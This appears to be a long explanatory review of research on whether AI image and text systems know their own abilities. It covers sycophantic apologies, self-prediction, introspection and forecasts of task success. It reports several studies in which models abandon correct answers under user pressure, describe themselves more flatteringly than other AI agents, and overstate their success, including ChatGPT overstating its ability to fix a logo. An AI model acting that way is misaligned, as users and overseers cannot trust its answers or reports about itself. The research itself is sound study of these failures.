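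Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers far more readily than correct ones, with a difference of 51 percentage points under the fairly confident opposing opinion. It had often recalculated. The share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% without an objection to between 70% and 91% under four of the six polite objections, and most of those replies ended on the correct answer. An admission from this model would be good evidence of an error.

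Claude Haiku 4.5, from the same company, by contrast gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, by about 16 points when shown the same opinion. When it showed no working, it switched answers 98% of the time. On these problems, a switch by Haiku 4.5 was slight evidence that its first answer had been right.

So the learned-conversation explanation may be true of one text model and false of another, even when the same company makes both. Applying this to a map requires knowing whether the text model examined the picture again before it agreed. The apology itself doesn't show this, since Haiku 4.5's replies sometimes mentioned a recalculation but didn't include one.

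The effect of an objection also depends on what the user supplies. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated the statement that an answer is wrong from the correct answer itself. Saying only "I think that's wrong" turned correct answers into wrong ones and corrected almost none of the wrong ones. Of 81 errors that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked again, further requests for another answer corrected two, and starting a new chat corrected none. Telling the model the correct answer corrected between 75% and 95% of them, though many of those corrections just copied the user's words.

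"You're right, the map is tilted" may be a copy too. A stricter test would be to tell the system only that something is wrong with the map. It would then have to find the tilt itself, and if the map was not tilted, it would have to say that it found nothing wrong. If it apologised for an invented fault instead, that would be good evidence of a learned habit.

Agreement can also be reasonable without checking. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) asks whether models sometimes agree with users because they treat what users say as evidence. When a seemingly reliable source contradicted the user, models sided more often with the source, which pure deference to the user would not predict. Yao and colleagues likewise found that base models already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was nearly always wrong.

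It is sensible for a text model that cannot see the picture, as may have been the case in ChatGPT with DALL·E 3, to believe a user who can. Its apology then relies on the user's report, but it isn't insincere or irrational. A model that can see the picture has less reason to defer. Sensible deference also doesn't explain the behavior of several of the models that Yao and colleagues tested, which switched to the user's answer about as readily whether they had held their own firmly or loosely. A model that was weighing evidence would have resisted more when it held its answer firmly.

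### Inability claims from training text

"I can't make flat maps" is harder to explain as politeness, because it goes beyond what the user said. The model could have learned it from reviews, forum posts and manuals, which contain many statements that image generators garble lettering, miscount objects and ignore instructions about layout. A text model trained on them can produce a plausible list of weaknesses without any record of what its own image system draws.

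Such a list will often be out of date, as Davis's rerun suggests, partly because people have had longer to write about older systems.

OpenAI's developer interface lets a developer choose the chat model and the image model separately, which would allow a simple test. A researcher could keep the same chat model, switch between an old image model and a new one, and ask each time whether the system can draw a flat map. If the answer stayed the same while the success rate changed, the answer would not reflect the system's actual ability. The researcher would have to hide the image model's name from the chat model, which might otherwise use it to guess. Nobody seems to have published such a test, or traced a particular claim of inability to its source in training text.

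A copied claim can still be true and useful. A model that repeated OpenAI's warning about precise layouts could save a user hours of work without showing any knowledge of its own abilities.

### What models say about themselves

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models' descriptions of themselves are actually about themselves. They used nine evaluations of behaviour, including sycophancy, lying under pressure, demographic bias and knowledge of academic subjects. They tested twelve model entries: six small to mid-sized models, and Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with each of these three run both with and without extra reasoning.

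Each evaluation had many conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, a condition was an academic subject, and the researchers measured how often a model abandoned correct answers in that subject when a user insisted on another option. They then asked the model to predict its own rate for each condition and calculated the correlation between the predictions and the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means the predictions don't help distinguish high-rate conditions from low-rate ones.

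As a control, the researchers asked each model the same question about "capable AI agents in general", using the same information. They also checked how well the other models' predictions about themselves fitted that model. If a model has privileged self-knowledge, its own predictions about itself should be more accurate than either of these other sets of predictions.

| What supplied the prediction | Average over the evaluations | Capability evaluation only |
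|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from the same description | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The model, about itself, given the exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.43 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | +0.28 | +0.40 |
| Other models, about themselves, given the exact test questions | +0.35 | +0.62 |
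| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 | +0.83 |

Models predicted their own behaviour poorly when given only a description. They did better when given the exact questions, but their predictions about AI agents in general matched their behaviour about as well, and the other models' predictions about themselves matched it better. A model's predictions about itself also matched other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (+0.25 against +0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a general theory of how AI assistants behave and apply it to themselves.

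They suggest that models pick up this theory from text about AI assistants, and that ordinary training doesn't reward a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. Larger models did not clearly do better on the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, though the uncertainty was too wide to rule out a small improvement. Showing a model its past results raised the correlation to +0.19, but Claude Sonnet 4, as an outside analyst, reached +0.28 with the same record. Fine-tuning on such records could teach a model to predict particular behaviours, but it also changed those behaviours, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before fine-tuning.

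Predictions made with the exact questions still added a little (+0.12) after allowing for other models' behaviour. This could be a trace of self-knowledge or just a better reading of the questions. Some other studies do find limited self-knowledge.

Models consistently gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given a description estimated their own rates 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. With the exact questions, the gap was 9 points. On academic knowledge, where a high score is good, they rated themselves higher. An image system with the same bias would tend to overstate its abilities, as ChatGPT did when Kimberly asked whether it could fix her logo. A claim of inability goes against this bias, so it must have another cause, perhaps a tendency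 to agree with a user who has complained three times.

The capability evaluation is the closest of the nine to a question about drawing, because it asks where a model will succeed. The models answered 20 multiple-choice questions in each academic subject and predicted their accuracy. They mostly found the same subjects hard. To see how much was left for self-knowledge to explain, Blandfort and Pawar calculated

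1 − (r / c)²,

where r is the correlation between a model's results and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that the noise in the measurements allows. For capability, this share was about 0.04. For some of the evaluations of models acting as agents, it was about 0.97.

So little was specific to each model that a generic answer could be very accurate. The other models' average results predicted a model's accuracy at +0.83 without any input from that model. Therefore, neither a correct prediction on this evaluation nor a failure to beat the generic answer is good evidence about whether a model has self-knowledge.

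None of the nine evaluations involved drawing, and nobody seems to have measured this share for image systems. If all image systems have trouble with flat maps, a text model could warn users correctly by repeating what people say about image generators in general. But these correlations measure something like discrimination, not calibration. A text model could correctly rank flat maps among the harder requests and still be wrong to say that its system can't draw them.

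## The view that the model sees the error but cannot use what it sees

An image system could keep drawing tilted maps even if its text model recognised the tilt every time. "The map is tilted" would then be an accurate report on the finished picture, not just a polite reply to a complaint. But recognising a tilt and drawing a map without one are different abilities, just as many people can see that a portrait looks nothing like the sitter and still can't draw a better one. The report might therefore not improve the next map.

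*The Self-Driving Car No AI Could Imagine* (Wittmann, 2026) describes a case that fits this view. Wittmann wanted a picture of a self-driving car taking driving lessons in Kiel, with an instructor in the passenger seat and nobody in the driver's seat. ChatGPT kept putting someone there. He rewrote the prompt several times, put the key detail in capitals and had a language model turn the request into a precise scene description. He gave the final prompt to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, once each, and all three drew a person in the driver's seat. When he showed a language model the result and asked for an evaluation, it recognised the mismatch. He doesn't quote his question, so he may have hinted at the answer.

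### How the same error comes back

The tilt can return at several points between the user's complaint and the next picture, and the evidence is much stronger for some of these points than for others.

The correction may get lost between the reply and the picture. Li, Zhang and Cui (2025), in *Have we unified image generation and understanding yet?*, told GPT-4o to add 3 to any number they mentioned. GPT-4o agreed, and when they wrote "2" it replied that it would use 5. They then asked for 2 dolphins and got 2. It also drew a dog on the literal left after they had told it that left meant right. These are a few examples from an old system, and a standing rule about numbers isn't quite the same as a correction to a picture. We also can't tell from the exchange whether the instruction for the picture mentioned 2 dolphins or 5. The same doubt applies to Davis's coffee cup, whose promised liner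 never appeared. A developer using OpenAI's current interface could settle it for a flat map by reading the revised prompt. If that prompt asks for a view from straight above and the map is still tilted, the text model passed the correction on and the failure came later.

The rest of the conversation can also spoil a good instruction. In *UReason*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 2,000 drawing tasks in which the model has to work out what to draw, for example by following a story in which someone takes off a hat. They tested eight open unified models under three conditions and reported the main results on 500 of the tasks. In the first condition, the model drew straight from the original request. In the second, it reasoned in writing, ended with a refined prompt, and drew with all of that text in its context. In the third, it drew from the refined prompt alone.

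BAGEL succeeded on 6.6% of the tasks when it drew directly, 17.8% with its reasoning in context and 62.6% from the refined prompt alone. All eight models did best from the refined prompt alone, though the weakest, UniMoE2, reached only 14.4%. The refined prompt was the same in the last two conditions, so BAGEL's reasoning had usually produced a usable description of what to draw, and the surrounding text lowered the success rate. Yang and colleagues suspect that words from the intermediate steps interfere with image generation.

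By the time a model has drawn a third flat map, the conversation contains several complaints, apologies and descriptions of tilt. A unified model that draws with all of this in context could have the same trouble. DALL·E 3 would not have had the trouble in this form, because it received only a prompt. Starting a new conversation with only the corrected description might therefore work better than complaining again.

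An earlier picture may also interfere if the system edits it and keeps its viewpoint, but this is conjecture because *UReason* varied only the text. Changing the viewpoint of a map moves almost everything in it, so keeping the old picture conflicts with correcting it. But edits can also change too much. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o to turn a horse's reflection into a lion's, it changed the horse as well.

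The phrase "no tilt" may itself encourage a tilt, though for maps this is also conjecture. The same effect is suspected in pictures that contained elephants after a user had asked for none. The hat task in *UReason* is related, because the request mentions a hat that the picture must not contain. On tasks of that type, BAGEL's success rate rose from 19% to 60% when it drew from the refined prompt alone. But that left out much more than the unwanted word, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of naming the unwanted object.

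A researcher could test both conjectures by requesting many maps in new conversations. Half the requests would include the old tilted map, and within each half some would say "no tilt" and others "seen from straight above". If the old picture or the unwanted word matters, the success rates should differ.

A generator may also draw a familiar scene instead of the requested one because that scene is common in its training images. Wittmann explains the driver in his car this way, since nearly every photograph of a moving car has a driver in it. He had no access to the training images, so this is an inference. However, he easily generated a car with nobody inside and used Photoshop to add the instructor. The generator could therefore draw an empty driver's seat, but had difficulty drawing one next to an occupied seat. The words "driver's seat" and "driving instructor" in his prompt could also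 have contributed.

If training images lead the generator to tilt a map that should be flat, the tilt would have to come from something like fantasy and tourist maps, which often show islands at an angle with mountains standing up. But atlases are full of flat maps, so it's less obvious here that training images favour the tilt. The wording of the request could determine which kind of map the generator imitates.

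### Questions a model can answer in words but not in pictures

If reading and drawing rely on different abilities, a unified model should sometimes know an answer and be unable to draw it. Niu and colleagues showed this for reasoning with puzzles such as drawing 3 − 2 erasers. In the same study, which used a test framework named UniSandbox, they also tested factual knowledge. They invented characters with features such as a favourite fruit, taught the facts to the language side of each model, and checked in text that the model had learned them. They then asked the model to draw the fruit or the character.

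The four models drew the right thing between 4% and 16% of the time. BAGEL scored 6%, which rose to 44% when it wrote out its reasoning before drawing. Most of the improvement came on tasks where it was given a name and had to draw a feature, such as Kaelorix's favourite fruit. It still scored only 15% when it was given a description and had to draw the right character.

Shi, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *RealUnify*, found a similar effect on tasks that need knowledge, mathematics or logic before drawing. BAGEL's success rate rose from 32.7% to 47.7% when it first solved the problem in text and used its answer as the instruction. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answers and GPT-Image-1 drew them, the success rate was 72.7%, against 37.5% for the best open unified model working directly. Two separate networks can therefore pass a solution between them quite well in plain text, so the division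 alone doesn't explain why a correction gets lost.

These results only partly explain the repeated tilt. They show that models fail to use knowledge they haven't put into words. In the flat-map exchange, the text model has already written that the map is tilted, so if the generator still draws a tilt, something else is causing it, such as interference from the rest of the conversation.

*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two abilities more directly, with 646 questions that a model can answer either in a sentence or in a picture. For example, a model is shown three ducks and two birds and has to swap the numbers. GPT-5-mini graded the answers and agreed with human graders 92% of the time on a sample. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two commercial systems.

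| Type of question | GPT-Image-1, in words | GPT-Image-1, in pictures | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, in words | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 95.9 | 68.0 | 94.6 | 62.6 |
| Swapping numbers | 25.0 | 10.0 | 19.0 | 1.0 |
| Following editing instructions | 95.7 | 90.4 | 73.4 | 77.7 |
| Reasoning | 73.0 | 56.1 | 61.3 | 30.5 |

Both systems correctly answered many questions in words that they got wrong in pictures. But on editing instructions, which are closest to a user's correction, GPT-Image-1 scored only about 5 points lower in pictures than in words, and Gemini scored slightly higher. When the user spells out the change, these systems can usually make it, at least for the kinds of edit in the test. On the number questions, the systems did badly in words too. A text model that miscounts the ducks in a picture can't reliably admit that their number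 is wrong, so these systems aren't always better at reading pictures than at drawing them. One caption pairs GPT-Image-1 with GPT-5-mini for the written answers, so OpenAI's figures may compare two different networks.

Wang and colleagues also combined each model's results into a gap score from 0 to 100, adjusted for task difficulty. GPT-Image-1 had a gap of 51, Gemini 63 and BAGEL 72. A weak model can have a small gap because it fails in both forms, so a small gap doesn't prove that the two abilities work together.

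The researchers then fine-tuned three open models to change about 100 pieces of knowledge, such as teaching them to treat a microwave oven as a rice cooker. Whether a model learned a change through written answers or through drawing, the change hardly carried over to the other. A developer who trained a text model to recognise tilted maps more reliably might therefore see no improvement in the maps.

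More recent systems still read pictures better than they draw them. *Unison* (Liu, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the objects, colours, counts and positions in a given picture, then had them draw the scene from its caption and checked the same details. The system listed as Gemini 3 Pro got 98.3% right when reading and 88.1% when drawing, the one listed as GPT-5.2 got 98.6% and 86.3%, and BAGEL got 96.0% and 82.5%.

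In another part of the test, models had to find mismatches between a picture and its caption without being told what to look for. BAGEL scored only 7.2%, although it had answered nearly every direct question about pictures correctly. GPT-5.2 scored 69.1% and Gemini 3 Pro 65.3%. Checking whether a map is tilted is much easier than finding what is wrong with it, and a user who complains about the tilt has already told the model what to check.

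### Pictures a model can draw but not describe

A model can also draw something more accurately than it describes it. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT-5 the titles of nine famous films and asked it to draw their posters and, in separate conversations, to describe them, without web search. For each poster, Claude Opus 4.1 helped compile a list of requirements and graded both versions, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The descriptions failed about 45% of the requirements and the drawings about 6%. For the second Harry Potter film, ChatGPT-5 wrote that Harry was holding a wand, but the poster shows him with a sword. Only the descriptions contained major inventions, such as extra characters.

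The nine posters were a favourable choice for finding such a gap, because websites show posters far more often than they describe them. Aerni and colleagues also left out Gemini and Grok, which couldn't reproduce any of the posters. The result therefore shows that the gap exists but doesn't establish that it is common. OpenAI hasn't published ChatGPT-5's architecture, so its drawings and descriptions may have come from different networks.

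To rule out that explanation, the researchers ran experiments on two open unified models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, training only the language part of each network. In the first experiment, the models learned to draw 600 invented people from their names. They drew the right hair, eyes and accessories far more often than not, but when asked about the same features in words, they scored little better than the 20% or so expected from guessing. In the second, the models learned made-up words for shapes, colours, patterns and positions, and could combine them correctly in new pictures. Janus-Pro put the object in the right place in about 97% of its pictures, yet scored below the 25% expected from guessing when asked which position a word meant. The questions were multiple-choice, which should have made the written task easier.

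This result is compatible with the idea that a model can see errors in its pictures, because ChatGPT-5 was describing posters from memory and might have described them well if it had been looking at them. The result matters more for a model's claim that it can't draw something, which a text model can make without drawing anything. If the model relies on what it can put into words, it may say that it doesn't know a poster well enough to draw it when it could draw it almost perfectly. Its claims about flat maps could be too pessimistic for the same reason.

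### When revising its own picture helps

If a model sees its errors but can't use what it sees, letting it inspect and revise its pictures should help little. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on BAGEL. Their version of the model draws a picture, looks at it, writes down what is wrong, and either stops or draws a revision, up to three times. The tests used 553 prompts from GenEval, a benchmark that checks objects, counts, colours and positions.

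The researchers first trained BAGEL to imitate 29,529 examples of this process, made with other models. It learned the format and wrote sensible criticisms, but it repaired only 20.59% of the pictures that were wrong at first. In one case it changed a tie to a dog and then back to the tie.

They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results instead of having it copy examples. For each starting picture, the model tried 16 different sequences of criticism and revision. An automatic checker scored every picture. A sequence earned reward R for a good final picture and for each improvement along the way, and lost reward for making a picture worse or stopping too early. Each sequence then received a training signal

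A = (R − average R of the 16) / max(standard deviation of R, 0.1),

limited to between −1 and 1. Training made the criticisms and drawing steps in above-average sequences more likely and those in below-average ones less likely. After this, BAGEL repaired 64.94% of its wrong pictures, without any help from the checker.

Fan and colleagues could also tell from the model's internal state whether a picture was right. Reinforcement learning barely changed this signal or the model's perception, yet the model chose better revisions afterwards and made repairs three times as often. This is the best evidence for the view. But the training changed the written criticisms as well as the drawing, so the results don't show that the fault had been in the drawing alone.

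They also count against a stronger version of the view, in which the system has no way to use what it sees. Even before reinforcement learning, 16 attempts included at least one correct repair for 78% of the wrong pictures used in training. If every picture had the same 20.59% chance of repair on every attempt, the figure would be

1 − (1 − 0.2059)¹⁶ ≈ 97.5%.

The comparison is rough because the two percentages come from different sets of prompts. It suggests that the chance of repair varied a lot between pictures, with some needing only another try and others failing almost every time. A map that came out tilted three times in a row could be either kind.

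Revision also spoils correct pictures. About 30% of BAGEL's first pictures were wrong, and repairs alone should have raised the score of the version trained only by imitation by about 6 percentage points. The score rose by about 2, which implies that the model spoiled roughly two pictures for every three it fixed. After reinforcement learning, it fixed about three for every one it spoiled. Its score on prompts for a single object still fell from 100% to 95%, while its score on positions rose from 47% to 89%. Revision helped most where the first picture was often wrong. An image system that revises a flat map after a false complaint risks the same kind of damage.

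The improvement carried over to three benchmarks that the researchers hadn't used in reinforcement learning, including one about world knowledge, where the score rose from 63% to 74%. GenEval's position tests cover things such as which object is on the left, and trouble with seeing a whole map from straight above may be harder to fix.

Other studies suggest that models aren't always good enough at seeing errors in the first place. *UniRL-Zero* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made a unified model judge pictures more accurately and correct the wrong ones more often. *UniRect-CoT* (2026) applies the criticism before the picture is finished. At each step the model estimates what the picture will look like, describes what it ought to show, and adjusts the drawing. This improved results for four models without extra training. Catching a tilt early may be easier than removing it from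 a finished map, although the method wasn't tested on viewpoint.

Wittmann argued that image generation has no step at which a model checks its output against the request. Three days after his post, OpenAI published its system card for Images 2.0, which has a thinking mode. The card doesn't establish whether that mode inspects finished pictures. In *Unison*, commercial systems had up to five rounds to edit a picture and revise the result. Their final pictures scored 77.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and 71.2% for GPT-5.2. Those scores don't measure improvement over the first picture, so they don't show how much the revisions helped.

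A model's judgement can also improve its drawing through training. Niu and colleagues had BAGEL solve puzzles with written reasoning, kept only the pictures that BAGEL itself judged correct, and trained it on those. When it then drew without written reasoning, its success rate on the simplest sums rose from 7% to 29%. Training directly on the harder code puzzles failed, and the model learned to draw the same object every time.

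### Seeing an error is not expecting it

A model can detect errors only in a picture that already exists. After reinforcement learning, BAGEL could repair nearly two thirds of its wrong pictures, but its first pictures were wrong about as often as before, because the researchers had trained only the revisions. The procedure did not require it to predict which prompts would go wrong. The language model that noticed Wittmann's unwanted driver was also examining a finished picture. It might have predicted as confidently as Wittmann did that the next prompt would work.

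A text model that reads its pictures accurately can learn from them during a conversation. If three maps come out tilted, it has good reason to think the fourth is less likely to come out straight. But a person who saw the same three maps would have the same reason, so the model's lower forecast would not be evidence of privileged self-knowledge.

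## The view that models know something about their own abilities

A text model can misjudge many individual maps and still know something about what its system can draw. Suppose it gives every street plan a 70% chance of success and every flat map of an island a 40% chance, but only half of the street plans and a tenth of the island maps come out right. Both forecasts are far too high, but a user could still learn from them which request is more likely to work.

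In several experiments, models gave higher chances of success to tasks they went on to complete than to tasks they failed, and some models used their forecasts to decide what to attempt. It is hard to tell where the information behind these forecasts comes from. A text model may know that island maps are hard for image systems in general, or for the system it belongs to in particular. Either would help the user, but only the second would be knowledge of the system's own abilities.

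### Training a model to predict whether it knows an answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained language models at Anthropic to estimate whether they could answer a question before they answered it. They had a model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 of the answers were right, the training data included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They then trained an extra output on the model to estimate the probability of a correct answer from the question alone.

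The table shows the AUROC of these estimates for the largest model (52 billion parameters). One version trained only on trivia, so its other four scores show whether the skill carried over to unfamiliar tasks. The other version trained on every task in the table except the maths word problems.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
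| Completing story passages | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

After training on trivia, the model could partly predict which sums and programs it would get right. But its probabilities on the new tasks were often badly off and mostly too low, and on the story passages nearly all of them were low. The version trained on four tasks was instead overconfident on the word problems. So the model was better at ranking unfamiliar tasks than at estimating how often it would succeed at them.

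The estimates also changed with the material in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model gave itself an 18% chance of answering correctly. The estimate rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed above the question. Hints for the word problems also raised the estimate, and wrong hints raised it less than good ones.

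But these estimates are numbers from an added output, not something the model wrote in a conversation. Kadavath and colleagues also tried having the model state its confidence in words, saw no major gains in early experiments, and continued with the added output. Their results show that a network can contain usable information about its chances of success, but not whether its ordinary replies express that information.

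### Knowledge of the model or of the question

Some questions are hard for every model, and a model could get a high AUROC just by recognising them. To test whether models can do more than this, Kadavath and colleagues took two models of the same size and design, trained on different text, and picked out the trivia questions that only one of them had answered correctly.

On the 650 questions that only model A got right, A's average estimate was 46.3% and B's was 40.9%. On the 826 that only model B got right, B's average was 47.7% and A's was 40.8%. Each model therefore had some information specific to itself, but its average estimate was only about six percentage points higher than the other model's.

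They also trained each model on the other's record of right and wrong answers. In predicting B's results, B reached an AUROC of 0.872 and A reached 0.846. In predicting A's results, both reached 0.863, so B learned to predict A's knowledge as well as A did. The success in the table probably came mostly from recognising hard questions, and only slightly from self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar's comparison with "AI agents in general" gave a similar result for academic knowledge in much newer models.

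### Whether a model predicts itself better than another model does

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) uses this comparison to test for introspection. It counts a fact about a model as introspective if the model can report it and a stronger model with access to the same training data cannot. For example, if a model says "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" after much negative feedback, another model could have concluded the same from that feedback. The statement could be introspective if the model had received no such feedback. By this standard, "I can't make flat maps" is not introspective when it follows three complaints about tilted maps.

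Their experiments used simpler facts. A model had to predict a property of its answer to a prompt, such as the answer's second letter or whether a number would be even, without writing the answer first. Before fine-tuning, models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common response. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new sets of questions.

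They also fine-tuned a second model on the first model's behaviour, using the same number and mix of examples. If the examples were the only source of information, the two models should have predicted that behaviour about equally well, but each model predicted itself better than the other model did. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o, the more capable model. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama. More data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

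In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions partly followed the change, matching its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

In an image system with a separate image generator, the text model's predictions probably would not follow the generator's behaviour. GPT-4o's predictions could follow its own behaviour because the same network produced both. If OpenAI replaces only the generator, nothing inside the text model changes.

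Binder and colleagues' explanation suggests that even a unified model would have difficulty predicting its own pictures. They propose that a model internally works out its answer and then reads off the property it was asked about. That seems feasible for a word or a number, but their models failed to beat the baseline of guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of their own response. A picture is also a long output, whether a model produces it as image tokens or refines it from noise, so a text model probably can't preview a map in this way.

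Forecasting success requires even more of a model. Binder and colleagues note that an answer's correctness, unlike its second letter, depends on facts outside the model. To forecast that a map will be flat, a text model would need to anticipate roughly how the map will look and judge whether that counts as flat.

The self-prediction advantage disappeared on one task relevant to apologies, predicting whether a model would switch its answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?" Llama's sycophancy was quite predictable, but Llama had no special insight into it. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time.

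Song and colleagues raised two objections to this work in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). The first is that Binder's models needed fine-tuning before they showed strong signs of introspection, so the results don't show that models can introspect without that training. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the model people talk to when they use ChatGPT to make maps has had no such training.

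The second objection is that the comparison depends on how similar the two models are. Suppose a model predicts its behaviour just by answering the question and describing its answer. Another model that would answer most questions the same way could predict the first model's behaviour nearly as well by answering them itself. A very different model would do badly, and its failure could be mistaken for evidence that the first model has privileged access to itself. A fair test of privileged access therefore has to account for this similarity, as Song and colleagues did by controlling for how similar the models' internal predictions were. They concluded that the models failed to introspect about their knowledge of language.

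### Forecasts before writing code

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) is the most direct test of forecasts that models state in words. The researchers showed models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 Python tasks and asked each model for its percentage chance of solving each task in one attempt. They warned the models that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very serious mistake. The models attempted the tasks in separate conversations.

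Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, so their forecasts were better than chance at separating the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. More capable models were not reliably better at predicting their own success. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and AUROC seemed to improve. Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, but several of them had higher AUROCs than most of the Claude models.

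The test excluded extended reasoning because a model that could reason before answering might have solved the task in its reasoning and then reported on the solution. This matters less for drawing, since written reasoning doesn't produce the map itself. The newest models tested were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

Barkan and colleagues didn't test whether one model's forecasts predicted another model's results equally well, but their tasks left room for self-knowledge. When they sorted the tasks for a later experiment, 271 had been solved by every model tested by then, 193 by none, and the other 676, well over half, by some models but not others. Part of that variation would be luck, because each model had a single attempt. Still, on those 676 tasks, a forecast based only on how hard the task looked could not have been right for every model.

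People also find it difficult to forecast how they will do before attempting a task. Barkan and colleagues cite earlier work in which people and language models forecast their success at trivia and at interpreting hand-drawn illustrations. The models were typically about as accurate as people, or more accurate. Poor calibration therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has no self-knowledge, since by that standard most people would have none either.

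### Learning from failure

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model 512 sequences of nine programming contracts. Half of the contracts were within the model's ability. A correct solution earned a dollar and a wrong one cost a dollar. Before each contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. The full history of the sequence stayed in the conversation, including the result of each accepted contract, and the researchers instructed the model to learn from its failures.

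All the models remained overconfident. Their average forecasts stayed above 50% to the end, although they could do only half of the tasks. GPT 4.1's forecasts and acceptance rate barely changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. ChatGPT's confidence similarly did not change after its three failures on Kimberly's logo.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 changed its behaviour much more. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, the share a perfect judge would accept, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious but no better at telling feasible tasks from impossible ones, and its stated forecasts had fallen only a little.

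Caution can pay because it puts a forecast to use. If a model accepts a share *a* of the contracts it can fulfil and a share *b* of those it can't, its average profit per contract offered is

(a − b) / 2 dollars.

In an invented example, a model accepts 95% of the feasible contracts and 90% of the impossible ones. It earns 2.5 cents per offer, out of a maximum of 50, because almost all its forecasts are high enough for it to accept. If it becomes stricter and accepts 65% of the feasible contracts and 35% of the impossible ones, it earns 15 cents. It could rank the contracts by their chance of success in the same order both times. A model's forecasts can therefore help distinguish tasks that will fail from those that will succeed, but the model gets almost no benefit from this if it is confident about everything.

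This result is limited evidence of self-knowledge because of how Barkan and colleagues chose the contracts. They took the feasible ones from tasks that every model had solved and the impossible ones from tasks that every model had failed. Any model's forecast would have been equally accurate for any other model, so a model could have earned the full profit just by recognising hard programming tasks.

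The experiment gives clearer evidence about whether models act on their forecasts. Each model accepted contracts when its stated chance of success was above a rough threshold, and Barkan and colleagues could explain nearly all the decisions this way. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, a LessWrong forum post with preliminary results, also reports that recent models can act on their confidence in their own knowledge. How well they do so varies with the kind of question and how it is presented. These models were deciding whether to attempt a task, so their decisions don't show that a low forecast would improve the attempt itself.

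In a third experiment, ten models worked on longer software repairs and gave a new forecast after every step. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the forecasts to improve as the models got to know the problem. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence at first rose faster on repairs that would succeed than on those that would fail, which made their forecasts better at distinguishing the two, but by the later steps the forecasts were worse at this than at the start. Models with extended reasoning did no better than the others. An image system that plans a map and revises it several times could likewise become more confident without the map getting any flatter.

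### Forecasts that follow the task more than the model

Newer results suggest that models base their forecasts of success largely on the task and adjust too little for their own weaknesses. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models for their chance of completing command-line tasks, such as repairing a repository or setting up a service. GLM-5.2 was among the strongest openly available models, while Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B were small enough to run on a consumer device. Each model gave its forecast from the task description before taking any action.

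All three overestimated their success, by 13, 22 and 38 percentage points respectively on TBLite, a benchmark of 100 tasks, and by 15, 24 and 41 points on the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. Adding each overestimate to the model's success rate on a single attempt gives its approximate average forecast.

| Model | TBLite, success | TBLite, forecast | Terminal-Bench 2.1, success | Terminal-Bench 2.1, forecast |
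|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

Each model forecast a lower success rate on the harder benchmark, so the forecasts were not arbitrary. But on TBLite, the three models' success rates spanned 31 points, while their forecasts spanned only about 9. Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training for this kind of work, succeeded more often than Qwen3.5-9B but forecast a lower success rate, so the two models' forecasts did not reflect the improvement.

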